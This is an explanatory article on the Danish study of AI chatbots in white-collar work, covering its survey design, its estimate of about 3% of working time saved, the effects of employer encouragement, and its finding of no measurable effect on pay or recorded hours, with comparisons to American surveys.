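# The Danish study finding that AI saves working time and creates new work

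## What did the Danish study report?

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) examined how AI chatbots affected white-collar workers in Denmark. People who used a chatbot at work reported saving about 3% of their working hours, or roughly 15 minutes in an eight-hour day. A minority of them reported tasks they had not done before chatbots came. Over the two years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, users' pay and recorded hours followed the same trends as those of comparable non-users, so Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on either.

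An AI chatbot is a program that reads a request in ordinary language and writes a reply. A clerk might use one to draft a routine letter, a teacher to get ideas for a lesson, and a software developer to write a few lines of code. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. About 80% of the Danish users had used it for work, and Microsoft Copilot came second. Many employers had also bought a chatbot, usually a version of ChatGPT with added data security.

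"Recorded hours" here means the working hours in Denmark's official employment records, which may differ from the hours a person actually works. Someone who finishes a report early and spends the rest of the afternoon on another one has saved time, but their recorded hours stay the same. A 3% time saving is therefore consistent with no change in recorded hours.

### Why economists disagreed

Workers have adopted chatbots faster than any earlier technology, but forecasts of how this will affect jobs differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard open with two from 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and drive unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, calculated that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points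 a year to the growth of total factor productivity over the next ten years, or less than 0.7% in total. Total factor productivity is the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Strictly speaking, these forecasts are about different things. If enough companies replaced their junior staff with software that was only slightly cheaper, many jobs would disappear while productivity hardly rose. Still, it is hard to believe both forecasts, and in 2025 there was little direct evidence to choose between them.

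In earlier experiments, researchers gave some workers a chatbot and others none, set them the same kind of task, and often found productivity gains above 15%. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the first version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) gave several reasons not to apply these figures to the whole economy. In some experiments, the chatbot made results worse because people used it for tasks it was bad at. The experiments also tended to cover the occupations with the most to gain, under better conditions than most workplaces offer.

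Higher productivity may not lead to higher pay. If a marketing assistant writes copy 15% faster, her employer might raise her pay, ask her for more copy, give her other work, or hire one fewer assistant next year. It might also do nothing, if it never notices. An experiment that ends when the task ends cannot show which of these happens. Researchers would need data on who uses a chatbot and how their pay changes afterwards, and few datasets include both.

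Many studies estimate how far a chatbot could help with the tasks in each occupation, then compare the most "exposed" occupations with the rest. But an exposed occupation can lose jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and an exposure score doesn't indicate whether the firms cutting jobs had ever bought a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used one, and linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

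The study counts against the claim that chatbots had already noticeably changed pay or hours by the end of 2024 in the jobs most exposed to them. It does not settle the argument between Amodei and Acemoglu, who make weaker claims about longer periods. The study's records stop in December 2024, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030 and Acemoglu's to the mid-2030s. Using newer Danish data, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that by late 2025, firms that took up AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their earlier employment path than other firms had, although wages still did not respond.

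### One study, two titles

Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, was an assistant professor there when the study's first version came out, and Emilie Vestergaard was a PhD student in economics at the University of Copenhagen, as Fortune (2025) reported. They ran two surveys with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, one in November and December 2023 and the other a year later. The first covered ChatGPT and led to a separate paper on which workers had adopted it. The second, which produced most of the study's results, covered all chatbots and added questions about what employers had done to promote them and how work had changed.

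The first version is dated 9 May 2025. The current one, a discussion paper from the Berlin research institute RFBerlin, is dated 13 March 2026. Both use the same survey answers, but the later version follows people's pay for six months longer.

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pay records run to | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average time saving, by users' own estimate | 2.8% of working hours | about 3% of working hours |
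| People reporting new tasks | 8.4% of workers | about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots; about 17% of users whose employers did |
| Average effect on pay that the data rule out | more than 1% | more than 2% |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The 8.4% for new tasks is a share of workers, including some who never use a chatbot, while the later figures cover only users, so they don't show a doubling between 2025 and 2026. The pay estimates centre on zero in both versions. The later one has a wider margin around it, so its looser bound doesn't mean that an effect had begun to show. Even the wider margin rules out an average pay rise for users that matched a 3% time saving.

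The bigger change is in how Humlum and Vestergaard interpret the numbers. In 2025 they presented the study as a challenge to "narratives of imminent labor market transformation". In 2026 they describe a transformation that has already begun but does not show up in the usual statistics. In the new title, "still waters" refers to pay and hours, and "rapid currents" refers to the spread of chatbots through workplaces and the rearrangement of tasks that came with it. They compare the situation to Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

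The rewriting seems to have happened in stages. An abstract on the website of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute already includes the 2% bound and the phrase "task restructuring", but it has the old title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and still ends by disputing that disruption is imminent.

New analysis accounts for part of the shift. The 2026 version adds a finding that chatbot users changed occupation somewhat more often than others, and a closer look at jobs for workers in their early twenties. The rest is interpretation, and some of the wording goes slightly beyond the data. The new abstract ends by saying that technological change reshapes work "well before it surfaces in earnings or hours", which assumes that it will surface. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary for general readers, similarly quotes Humlum as saying the changes "have not yet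 surfaced in workers' paychecks". They may well surface later, but a line that stays flat until December 2024 fits a permanently small effect equally well. Humlum and Vestergaard are more careful in the body of the paper, where they offer part of their account as a conjecture.

The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates economists' working papers, kept the same number, 33777, for both of the study's titles. A reader who follows that number from a news story of May 2025 now finds Humlum and Vestergaard's rewritten abstract, which has a different bound on pay and a different emphasis from the story.

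Humlum and Vestergaard also changed the acknowledgements for the 2026 version, where they thank Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, alongside their research assistant. In their late-2024 survey, they had asked only about chatbots.

### What the short version leaves out

Much of the press coverage dates from May 2025 and concerns the first version. Fortune called the effect on time and money negligible, which is fair for money but debatable for time. TechRadar's article is headlined *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, but its text gives the time saving of 2.8%. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica highlighted the new tasks in an article headlined "Time Saved by AI Offset by New Work Created, Study Suggests", a headline repeated in ArnoldIT's *Staunching the Flow of Street People and Van Lifers* (2025).

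The word "offset" needs care because it implies that the new tasks took up the time chatbots had saved, which neither version of the study shows. Humlum and Vestergaard report how many people have new tasks, but not how many hours those tasks take. Depending on the occupation, between 64% and 90% of users said that chatbots saved them time, whereas only 8.4% of workers in the first version reported new tasks. A full offset is therefore unlikely for most people, since most of those who saved time had no new tasks.

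In the 2026 version, 85% of the users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks in their job, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or more leisure. FlowingData (2025), a website about statistics and charts, had anticipated this in its report on the first version, asking whether employers would simply expect the freed time to go into something else. Doing other tasks is different from taking on work that exists only because of AI, but readers of a headline about "new work" can easily confuse the two.

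The study's respondents come from 11 occupations and are not a cross-section of Danes, which short accounts of the study also tend to leave unclear. Teachers and office clerks are the two largest groups. The rest work in software development, IT support, accounting, law, marketing, financial advice, human resources, customer service and journalism.

Humlum and Vestergaard chose these occupations because chatbots can save time on at least one typical task in each, and because the official records identify them clearly and include enough people in each. Together, the occupations account for about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. The study leaves out many other workers, including nurses, electricians and shop assistants.

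Studying these 11 occupations makes the finding on pay more informative. If chatbots had changed earnings anywhere by the end of 2024, the change would most likely have appeared in these jobs, so finding no effect there tells us more than finding none among bus drivers would. But the average time saving of 3% is not an estimate for the whole country, because a survey of the entire Danish workforce would presumably have found fewer users. Savings also varied widely among the 11 occupations, from 0.7% of working hours for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals.

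The other common mistake is to treat all 25,000 workers in the sample as chatbot users. TechRadar's summary does this when it says they saw a 2.8% saving "after using GenAI chatbots". The sample that Humlum and Vestergaard analyse in the 2026 version consists of 14,790 users and 10,006 non-users, and the time saving is an average over the users alone. If the non-users count as having saved nothing, the average over the whole sample is a little under 2%.

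The study also counts as a user anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work, even a few times. The 3% is therefore an average over people who open ChatGPT every morning and people who tried it twice and stopped. About 16% of users reported saving more than an hour on the days when they used a chatbot. The average badly understates the benefit they reported and overstates it for many other users.

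Humlum and Vestergaard included 10,006 non-users in the same occupations to show how pay would probably have changed without AI. Everyone's pay changes over two years through inflation, promotions and annual negotiations, so a rise in the users' earnings alone would be weak evidence that AI had raised them. A few of the non-users also had new work because of AI, notably teachers, some of whom now have to deal with homework that their pupils had a chatbot write.

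## Who was surveyed, and what were they asked?

Humlum and Vestergaard used Denmark's employment records to choose whom to invite to the survey and then to track the pay and hours of the people who answered.

### Choosing the occupations and the people

Humlum and Vestergaard chose occupations that had a task on which chatbots could save time, could be clearly identified in the records, and had enough workers. To judge the first criterion, they used O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation, and a rating of those tasks that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. For the second, they looked for a clear set of codes in the international classification of occupations.

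| Occupation | Employees in Denmark, October 2022 | Survey respondents, late 2024 | Share whose own answer matches the occupation on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 146,252 | 6,488 | 97% |
| Teachers | 84,197 | 6,440 | 100% |
| Software developers | 56,896 | 2,799 | 86% |
| Accountants | 33,284 | 2,793 | 86% |
| Legal professionals | 24,238 | 2,106 | 81% |
| Marketing professionals | 22,043 | 1,781 | 69% |
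| Financial advisers | 18,253 | 1,243 | 96% |
| IT support specialists | 14,170 | 1,470 | 79% |
| HR professionals | 9,843 | 849 | 73% |
| Journalists | 9,620 | 325 | 98% |
| Customer support specialists | 6,672 | 631 | 79% |

The researchers aimed to divide 115,000 invitations equally among 11 occupations, or about 10,450 each. Where an occupation had fewer members than that, they invited everyone in it and divided the spare invitations among the others.

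The responses were much less evenly spread across occupations. Clerks and teachers make up 48% of the respondents in the table, and journalists about 1%. Journalism is a small occupation, but Denmark has more than 9,000 journalists, so its size can't fully explain their low share. The charts of pay effects by occupation omit journalists, and any figure for journalists alone is based on very few people.

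For each occupation, Humlum and Vestergaard drew workplaces at random and invited everyone there who did that job, such as all the teachers at a school. In the largest 2.5% of workplaces, they drew individuals instead, so that a few huge employers wouldn't dominate the sample.

The survey invited whole groups of colleagues. People who work together tend to resemble each other, so 25,000 of them provide less information than 25,000 people picked separately, and the margins of error account for this. The advantage of inviting colleagues is that they can confirm each other's answers. The survey asked workers, not managers, about the employer's policy on chatbots, and about 18% didn't know what it was. But nearly 17,000 respondents had at least one colleague in the same job who also took part, and what the colleagues said about the employer's encouragement strongly predicted what the respondent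 said.

### The invitation

Statistics Denmark sent the invitations in November 2024 through the digital mailbox that Danes use for official post. The letter's heading was "Artificial intelligence and your job tasks". It explained in a sentence what AI chatbots are, and told people that they had been chosen because chatbots might be relevant to their occupation and that the questionnaire would take about ten minutes. Everyone who finished it entered a prize draw. Three reminders followed, two by e-mail and one by text message.

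The letter's heading names the survey's subject, which may have put off people who had never used a chatbot and assumed they had nothing to contribute. The questionnaire's opening page says that participation matters whatever people know about AI, but the letter doesn't, so people would have seen this only after clicking the link.

Of the 115,000 people invited, 30,411 responded. Among these, 26,925 still worked in one of the 11 occupations and 25,241 completed the questionnaire. Humlum and Vestergaard could link 24,796 of the completed questionnaires to the official records, or 21.6% of those invited. They describe this share as comparable to those in earlier Danish surveys.

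The 2023 survey also went to 115,000 people. The later paper uses it mainly to identify early adopters, meaning people who were already using ChatGPT within a year of its launch. Neither survey recorded when each person started using chatbots, so the study can't compare someone's pay just before and just after they started. Instead, it uses November 2022 as the starting point for everyone.

### Four blocks of questions

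The questionnaire began with questions about the respondent's occupation and six tasks typical of it. Journalists, for example, rated how important writing commentaries, columns or scripts was to their job, on a scale from "not important" to "extremely important". With these answers, the researchers could compare people who do similar work, since two accountants may spend their days quite differently.

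The second block covered chatbot use. People said which chatbots they had heard of, which they had used, and whether they had used them for work, leisure or both. They also said how often they used them, choosing from never, a few times, monthly, weekly or daily. Those who had used one at work then marked which of the six tasks they had used it for and estimated how long they used it on the days they did. ChatGPT users also said whether they paid for a subscription.

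In the third block, people reported whether their employer encouraged using chatbots, allowed it without encouraging it, banned it or had no policy. They also said whether their workplace had its own chatbot and whether their employer had arranged any training they had taken.

The last block covered effects: time saved, quality, creativity, job satisfaction, pay and workload. Almost all of these questions were multiple choice. The main exception was a text box where people with new kinds of tasks could describe them.

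The questionnaire did not cover image generators or the older kinds of AI that banks use to spot fraud. The answer option "Copilot (developed by Microsoft)" is slightly ambiguous because Microsoft has used the name for both an office assistant and a tool that helps programmers write code.

### What the employment records add

Statistics Denmark's employee register, known by its Danish abbreviation BFL, has monthly figures on earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every employee job in the country since 2008. Because the invitations went to people identified in this register, the researchers could link each person's answers to their employment history. They worked with coded identity numbers, so they didn't see who anybody was.

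With the records, workers don't have to remember what they earned in October 2022. The records also show whether chatbot users were already following different trends from other workers before chatbots existed, and they cover colleagues who ignored the survey or have since left the workplace. One important gap is that the data on companies' revenue and output stop in 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore could not check whether firms that adopted chatbots went on to produce more, and their evidence on productivity comes from what workers told them.

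*Employees (monthly)*, Statistics Denmark's documentation for its published statistics on employees, defines a paid hour as one that an employer has paid wages for or that a salary covers. A full-time job is 160.33 paid hours a month, or 37 a week. The numbers come from employers' reports to the tax authority. Where an employer reports no hours, or an implausible number, Statistics Denmark fills in an estimate. These estimates made up about 15% of all hours in 2008 but are now usually below 5%.

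This documentation doesn't mention unpaid overtime, and "covered by a salary" is open to interpretation. If a lawyer on a fixed salary works until nine in the evening, the phrase could include or exclude her extra hours.

It is fairly clear that the paid hours in Statistics Denmark's employee statistics exclude unpaid overtime. The agency's *Working time accounts*, which take their paid hours for recent periods from those statistics, include paid overtime in hours worked and explicitly exclude unpaid overtime. Statistics Denmark adds an allowance for unpaid overtime only in the national accounts, and it would have little reason to do so if the paid hours already included it.

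A sample payslip in *Understand your payslip*, a guide from the Danish union IDA, illustrates this. The employer reports 160.33 hours to the tax authority for the month and 641.32 for the year so far, exactly four times the monthly figure. This is only one example, but it's unlikely that anyone worked exactly the same hours four months running, so the figure looks like the standard monthly hours in the contract.

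Recorded hours would therefore change if someone went part-time, lost their job or did more paid overtime, but not if a teacher spent her evenings checking whether pupils had written their own essays. Finding no change in these records is good evidence that employers did not pay for more or fewer hours, but weak evidence about how long people actually worked, particularly those on fixed salaries.

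### Who answered, and who didn't

The final sample includes just over a fifth of the people invited, but on the characteristics in the official records, respondents differ little from the full group of workers Humlum and Vestergaard sampled from. Women make up 56% of both groups. Respondents earn about 3% more, are three years older on average (46 against 43), and have about a year more work experience.

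Chatbot users tend to be younger than non-users, so an older sample may slightly understate how common chatbot use is. This matters less for the study's comparisons of pay between users and non-users, because they take age into account.

A survey can match the population on age and earnings and still attract mostly AI enthusiasts. To test for this, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize offered in the letters, giving people a chance to win 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 kroner.

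If enthusiasts are keener to answer, a small prize would attract mainly them, while a large one would also bring in people who don't care about the subject but want the money. Reported chatbot use should therefore fall as the prize goes up. If it doesn't, willingness to answer probably has little to do with chatbot use, and there is less reason to worry about the people who didn't respond.

The larger prizes brought in more people. About 20% of those offered 1,000 kroner completed the survey, compared with 23% of those offered 10,000. Answers were very similar across prize levels. Among respondents offered the lowest prize, 69% had used a chatbot for some purpose, and the share at each higher prize was within about a percentage point of that. The share who had used one for a core task of their job also varied little.

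Use at work was the exception, at 49% with the lowest prize and about two points lower with the two highest. Differences of that size would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The small drop implies a much larger difference between the people who would have answered anyway and those the bigger prize brought in. Out of every 100 people invited, roughly 20 would have answered for 1,000 kroner, and 10,000 kroner brought in three more. For the average to fall by two points, only about a third of the additional respondents can have used a chatbot at work, compared with about half of the original 20.

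That calculation is rough, and the gap may still be due to chance, since the same table compares the prize groups on seven other characteristics and answers. If the gap is real, the survey somewhat overstates how many people in these occupations used chatbots at work.

Even with a prize of 10,000 kroner, 77% of the people invited did not complete the survey, and the experiment provides only limited evidence about what they are like. The published comparison covers whether people used chatbots, but not how much time they saved or whether they had new tasks. It would matter a good deal if people whose workload had grown skipped the ten-minute questionnaire because they had less time for it. Neither the prizes nor the official records can rule out this bias.

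Humlum and Vestergaard also compared the occupation people gave in the survey with the one on record. These matched for 87% of respondents on average, and for nearly all teachers. The mismatches were mostly between similar jobs. For example, 13% of those registered as IT support called themselves software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute most of the mismatches to outdated records, since firms often don't update the occupation code when an employee changes roles. The comparison suggests that people read the questions and that their answers were linked to the right records, but it can't show that they accurately judged something as hard to estimate as minutes saved.

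### Which chatbots people used

Among respondents, 53% had used ChatGPT for work, 29% had used Copilot, 6% had used Google's Gemini, and 3% each had used Claude and Perplexity. Twelve percent had used some other chatbot, often one their employer had set up. The shares add up to more than the 64% who had used any chatbot for work because many people had tried several.

Copilot use depended heavily on employers. In workplaces with a standard chatbot product, 54% had used Copilot, compared with 24% in workplaces with no chatbot of their own. ChatGPT use depended on employers far less, and 52% had used it for work even where the employer provided no chatbot.

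Far fewer respondents used a chatbot regularly than had tried one. Only 35% used any chatbot for work at least weekly, and 16% did so daily.

The 64% figure for use at work falls to 60% in the sample linked to the employment records, which most of the analysis relies on, and to 49% in the prize comparison. The linking lost only a few hundred people, too few to explain the first difference, let alone the second. A figure more precise than "around 60%" is probably not justified.

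### Is Denmark a special case?

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that Danish workplaces are similar to American ones, which would make their findings more relevant outside Denmark. They cite surveys in which Danish workers took up generative AI at about the same rate as Americans. They also describe hiring and firing costs as low and similar to those in the United States, although the studies they cite for this date from 2004 and 2013. If employers can easily hire and dismiss people, any effect of AI on jobs should appear sooner than in a country with strict employment protection.

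Denmark's labor market differs most from America's in the role of unions. About 65% of Danish workers belong to a union and collective agreements cover 81%, though many of those covered still negotiate part of their pay themselves.

Danish use of AI has also grown a great deal since the survey. *Kun en bred indsats kan sikre produktivitetsgevinster fra AI*, a column by the Aarhus University researchers Koch and Kjeldsen, cites Statistics Denmark figures showing that the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, when it reached 75% among the largest firms. These figures aren't comparable with the 64% of workers who had used a chatbot, because they cover AI of every kind and count a firm as using AI even if only one person there does.

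## How much working time did AI save?

People in the Danish survey who ticked "saved time at work" estimated how much time chatbots had saved them per day of use. They chose from three answers: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or more than an hour. Humlum and Vestergaard converted these answers into a share of working hours, and their figure of about 3% depends a good deal on how they did it.

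### From minutes to a percentage

The researchers converted each answer to 7.5, 37.5 or 90 minutes. The first two values are the midpoints of their answer bands. The top band has no upper limit, so 90 is a judgement.

Next, they averaged those minutes over all of a person's working days. They counted the minutes in full for daily users, divided them by 5 for weekly users, since a week has five working days, and divided them by 21.67 for monthly users. For people who had used a chatbot only "a few times", they divided by 65, which amounts to four uses a year. They then divided the result by 480 minutes, an eight-hour day, to get the share of hours saved.

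Suppose an accountant chose the middle answer. Her 37.5 minutes are 7.8% of an eight-hour day, so she counts as saving 7.8% of her hours if she uses a chatbot daily. If she uses one weekly, she counts as saving 1.6%, and if monthly, 0.4%. Everyone who reported a saving falls into one of twelve cells:

| Time saved on a day of use | Daily user | Weekly user | Monthly user | Used a few times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
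| Under 15 minutes | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 7.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Over an hour | 18.8% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Most of these numbers are tiny, so the average is 3% even though 76% of users reported some saving. A monthly user who saves over an hour each time adds less to the average than a daily user who saves a few minutes. The other 24% count as zero.

About a quarter of chatbot users were daily users and another three in ten were weekly users, judging by the shares of all respondents who used a chatbot daily, weekly or at all. The remaining 45% used one less often, so none of them can be counted as saving more than 0.9% of their working time. Even if all users saved the same number of minutes on each day they used a chatbot, daily users would account for over three-quarters of the time saved.

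In the first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard put the average saving at 25 minutes per day of use, or about 5% of an eight-hour day. They used this to explain part of the gap between their result and the larger gains in experiments. An experiment typically measures one task that suits a chatbot, while the Danish figure also covers meetings, phone calls and all the days when workers didn't use a chatbot. Users spent only 2.2% of their working hours using a chatbot, less than the time they said it saved them. A chatbot can save more time than people spend using it. In an experiment on writing tasks that Humlum and Vestergaard cite, people needed about three minutes to get a usable text into their document and finished ten minutes sooner on average.

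The 3% average depends on how many minutes are assigned to each band. If everyone were at the bottom of their band (0, 15 or 60 minutes), each person's saving would shrink by at least a third, so the average would be 2% or less. Coding the top band as two hours instead of 90 minutes would raise the average to 4% at most.

The frequency categories also add some error. The survey offered no option between weekly and daily, so a person who used a chatbot three days a week had to pick one of the two. If that person was in the middle band, the correct figure would be 4.7%, but the formula gives either 1.6% or 7.8%. The assumption of an eight-hour day matters less. Using Denmark's 37-hour week, or 7.4 hours a day, would raise the 3.0% estimate to 3.2%.

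The average also gives every occupation the same weight. Humlum and Vestergaard don't state this, but their overall figure for each reported benefit matches a simple average of the 11 occupations. Journalism counts as much as teaching, which had about 20 times as many respondents. Weighting occupations by number of respondents would give about 2.5%. An average over users would probably be somewhat higher, since marketing professionals and software developers had the largest savings and the highest use.

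Weighting may also explain why the first version got 2.8% from the same answers. That figure was an average across occupations and employer policies. If users with and without their employer's encouragement were given equal weight, the average would have been lower, because users without encouragement were a minority and saved less time.

So "about 3%" is best read as 2% to 4%, and even that range is only right if people can judge their own time savings accurately.

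### Marketing staff saved far more than teachers

| Occupation | Users who saved any time | Users who saved over an hour on days of use | Average saving, share of working hours | Users who reported better quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 90% | 33% | 6.1% | 70% |
| Software developers | 84% | 27% | 5.6% | 53% |
| HR professionals | 84% | 19% | 3.5% | 64% |
| IT support specialists | 76% | 18% | 3.5% | 53% |
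| Customer support specialists | 72% | 12% | 3.0% | 57% |
| Legal professionals | 78% | 18% | 2.6% | 54% |
| Journalists | 67% | 11% | 2.5% | 39% |
| Office clerks | 69% | 13% | 2.2% | 56% |
| Financial advisers | 77% | 8% | 1.9% | 55% |
| Accountants | 71% | 9% | 1.6% | 52% |
| Teachers | 64% | 8% | 0.7% | 32% |

The share of users who saved any time varies fairly little between occupations, but the share of working hours saved varies almost ninefold. In an eight-hour day, the average marketing professional who used chatbots saved 29 minutes, while the average teacher who used them saved a little over three minutes.

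Much of that difference must come from how often people used a chatbot. Teachers, accountants and financial advisers were about equally likely to save over an hour on days they used one, but accountants saved more than twice the share of their total hours that teachers did, and financial advisers saved nearly three times the share. Legal professionals were more likely than customer support specialists to report a large saving on days they used a chatbot, yet they saved a smaller share of their hours overall.

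Teachers may save less time than marketing workers because a chatbot can help them prepare a lesson but not teach it, whereas someone in marketing may spend all day writing copy, which a chatbot can help with. This is a guess, because the survey didn't record how people divide their hours between such tasks.

Saving time was the most common benefit, but across the 11 occupations, 53% of users reported better quality, 48% said they were more creative, and 20% said they were happier in their jobs. Financial advisers saved less than 2% of their hours, but 55% of them said their work had improved. If they're right, the 3% figure for time saved leaves out part of the benefit, because someone who writes a better report in the same hour hasn't saved any time.

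### What difference did employers make?

About 43% of respondents said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. Another 21% said their employer allowed it without encouraging it, and 6% said their employer banned it. Among those who were encouraged, 61% also had a workplace chatbot, 39% had received training from their employer, and 29% had both.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared people of the same occupation and sex, and of similar age and potential experience, whose employers had taken different measures. The table shows their results for people whose employers did nothing, took one of the three measures, or took all three. The figures in the last two columns are the level among users whose employers did nothing plus the differences Humlum and Vestergaard estimated.

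| What the employer did | Ever used a chatbot for work | Used one daily | Users who saved any time | Users who saved over an hour on days of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% | 7% | 70% | 15% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% | 18% | 79% | 18% |
| Provided a chatbot only | 57% | 8% | 70% | 12% |
| Gave training only | 69% | 9% | 64% | 14% |
| All three | 93% | 28% | 82% | 19% |

Four in ten people whose employers did nothing to help still used a chatbot for work. Employers could encourage use, provide a chatbot or offer training. Encouragement, the cheapest of these measures, was associated with the largest increase in use and was the only one associated on its own with larger reported time savings. Users with a workplace chatbot but no encouragement or training were no more likely to have saved time than users whose employers had done nothing. Those with training alone were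 about six percentage points less likely.

Training can lower the average time saved among chatbot users without making anyone slower. Humlum and Vestergaard explain this with a simple model in which each worker weighs what they would gain from a chatbot against the trouble of starting to use one. The people with the most to gain start on their own. When an employer makes starting easier, the newcomers are mainly people who had not thought it worth the trouble, and they tend to gain less, which brings down the average.

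The figures in the table fit this quite well. With no initiative, 41% of workers used a chatbot and 70% of those saved time, so about 29% of all workers saved time. With training alone, many more workers used a chatbot and a smaller share of them saved time, but the same calculation gives 44% of all workers. If training changed nothing for those who would have used a chatbot anyway, a little over half of the additional users saved time, compared with 70% of the original ones.

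Another possible explanation, which Humlum and Vestergaard also mention, is that employers that train staff or buy a secure chatbot without encouraging its use mainly want to prevent misuse. A course that teaches staff which client data must never go into ChatGPT could be worthwhile even if it saves no time. The survey had no questions about what the courses covered, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from their content and how much from who took up chatbots.

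Many more workers used AI where employers encouraged it. These additional users would be expected to gain less from AI, which should have lowered the average benefit, but the average was higher. Humlum and Vestergaard infer that encouragement increases individual users' gains by enough to outweigh this selection effect.

Two possibilities weaken that inference. Employers may encourage chatbots where they are most useful, and enthusiastic users may be more likely to notice that their boss approves. Humlum and Vestergaard checked the first possibility by adjusting for each firm's age, size and productivity and each worker's tasks, and the results barely changed.

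For the second, they replaced each person's own account of the employer's policy with what colleagues in the same job said. Measured this way, encouragement raised the share of people who had ever used a chatbot by about 73 percentage points, twice the estimate based on people's own accounts. But its effect on the share of users who saved time fell from ten points to five, and the margin of error included zero. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that reported benefits depend more on whether people personally feel encouraged. The larger increase in use would also bring in more people with little to gain, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that encouragement fails to help individual users. Still, the evidence that encouragement gets people to use chatbots is much stronger than the evidence that it helps each of them save more time.

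The gap in chatbot use between men and women was also smaller where employers encouraged it. In the first version, women whose employers did not encourage chatbots were 12 percentage points less likely to have used one than comparable men in the same occupation. The gap was five points with encouragement and 3.6 with training from the employer. Where employers banned chatbots, use was about a third of its usual level, but the gap was still around 80% of its usual size, which suggests that men were more willing to use a chatbot despite a ban.

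The time saved depended far more on occupation than on whether employers encouraged AI use. In the paper's first version, the average saving ranged from 0.6% of hours for teachers who weren't encouraged to use AI to 6.8% for marketing professionals who were. Those figures are close to the two occupations' overall averages in the later version.

### How does 3% compare with other surveys?

The closest counterpart is an American survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Generative AI includes chatbots and other AI that produces content such as text or images. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that in November 2024, when the Danish survey was also under way,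 these users said they saved 5.4% of their working hours.

That is nearly twice the Danish figure, but much of the gap comes from who counts as a user. The American figure covers people who had used AI in the previous week, while the Danish one includes people who had tried a chatbot a few times and given up. Counting only those who used a chatbot at least weekly would raise the Danish average to roughly 5%. That is very close to the American result, although the Danes all worked in occupations that suit chatbots and the Americans did all kinds of jobs.

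Averaging over all workers, with non-users counted as zero, avoids having to define a user. The Danish average is a little under 2% of working time. The average for all employed Americans was 1.4% in the last quarter of 2024, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from the same American survey. Office jobs make a fairer comparison, and the averages that quarter were 2.0% in business and financial occupations and 2.5% for managers. Figures for single occupational groups vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and the one for business and finance fell to 1.5% in the next quarter.

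The Danish result was therefore ordinary for its time. But by the second quarter of 2026, the time saved across all American workers had risen from 1.4% to 2.2% of working hours, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. Managers' savings had reached 3.5% by the start of that year.

Much of that rise came from an increase in users. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* found that 21.8% of American workers had used generative AI in the week before the November 2024 survey. By mid-2026 the share was nearly four in ten, as Poleg notes in *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It*, a quarterly tracker. Dividing the 2.2% by that share gives a saving of 5% to 6% per user, close to the 5.4% of late 2024. The exact change per user is uncertain because Poleg puts the starting share at roughly three in ten, which would imply a smaller initial saving per user.

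The FRED Blog reported that the share of all working hours in which Americans used generative AI also grew, from 4.1% to 6.3% between early 2025 and 2026, while the share of hours it saved grew somewhat more slowly, from 1.6% to 2.2%.

A separate government survey gives similar results. In March 2026, 55% of American workers said they used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Its definition was broad and included voice recognition. Of those users, 30% had not used AI in the previous week, which leaves about 39% of all workers who had. The survey asked only this last group how much time they had saved:

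| Time saved in the previous week | Share of the previous week's users |
|---|---|
| AI took extra time | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The Danish survey had no answer like the one in the first row for people whom a chatbot had slowed down. They could only say that they had experienced no benefit, so they count as having saved no time rather than as having lost some. If their share was close to the American figure of 3%, this makes little difference to the average.

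A third of the workers who had used AI that week saved one to two hours. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* wrongly applies that share to everyone who uses AI on the job. In that larger group, the share is about 22%, since nearly a third of them had not used AI that week.

If each band is counted at its midpoint, and the top band at six hours, people who had used AI in the previous week saved about two hours on average. That is around 5% of a 40-hour week for those users and just under 2% for all workers, so the Census Bureau's results broadly agree with those of Bick and colleagues. They aren't evidence that the typical user was saving much more in 2026 than in 2024. In the November 2024 survey, 20.5% of people who had used AI in the previous week, and 33.5% of daily users, saved four hours or more, according to *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work*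 (2025), a summary by the American technology think tank ITIF. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 15% saved more than four hours.

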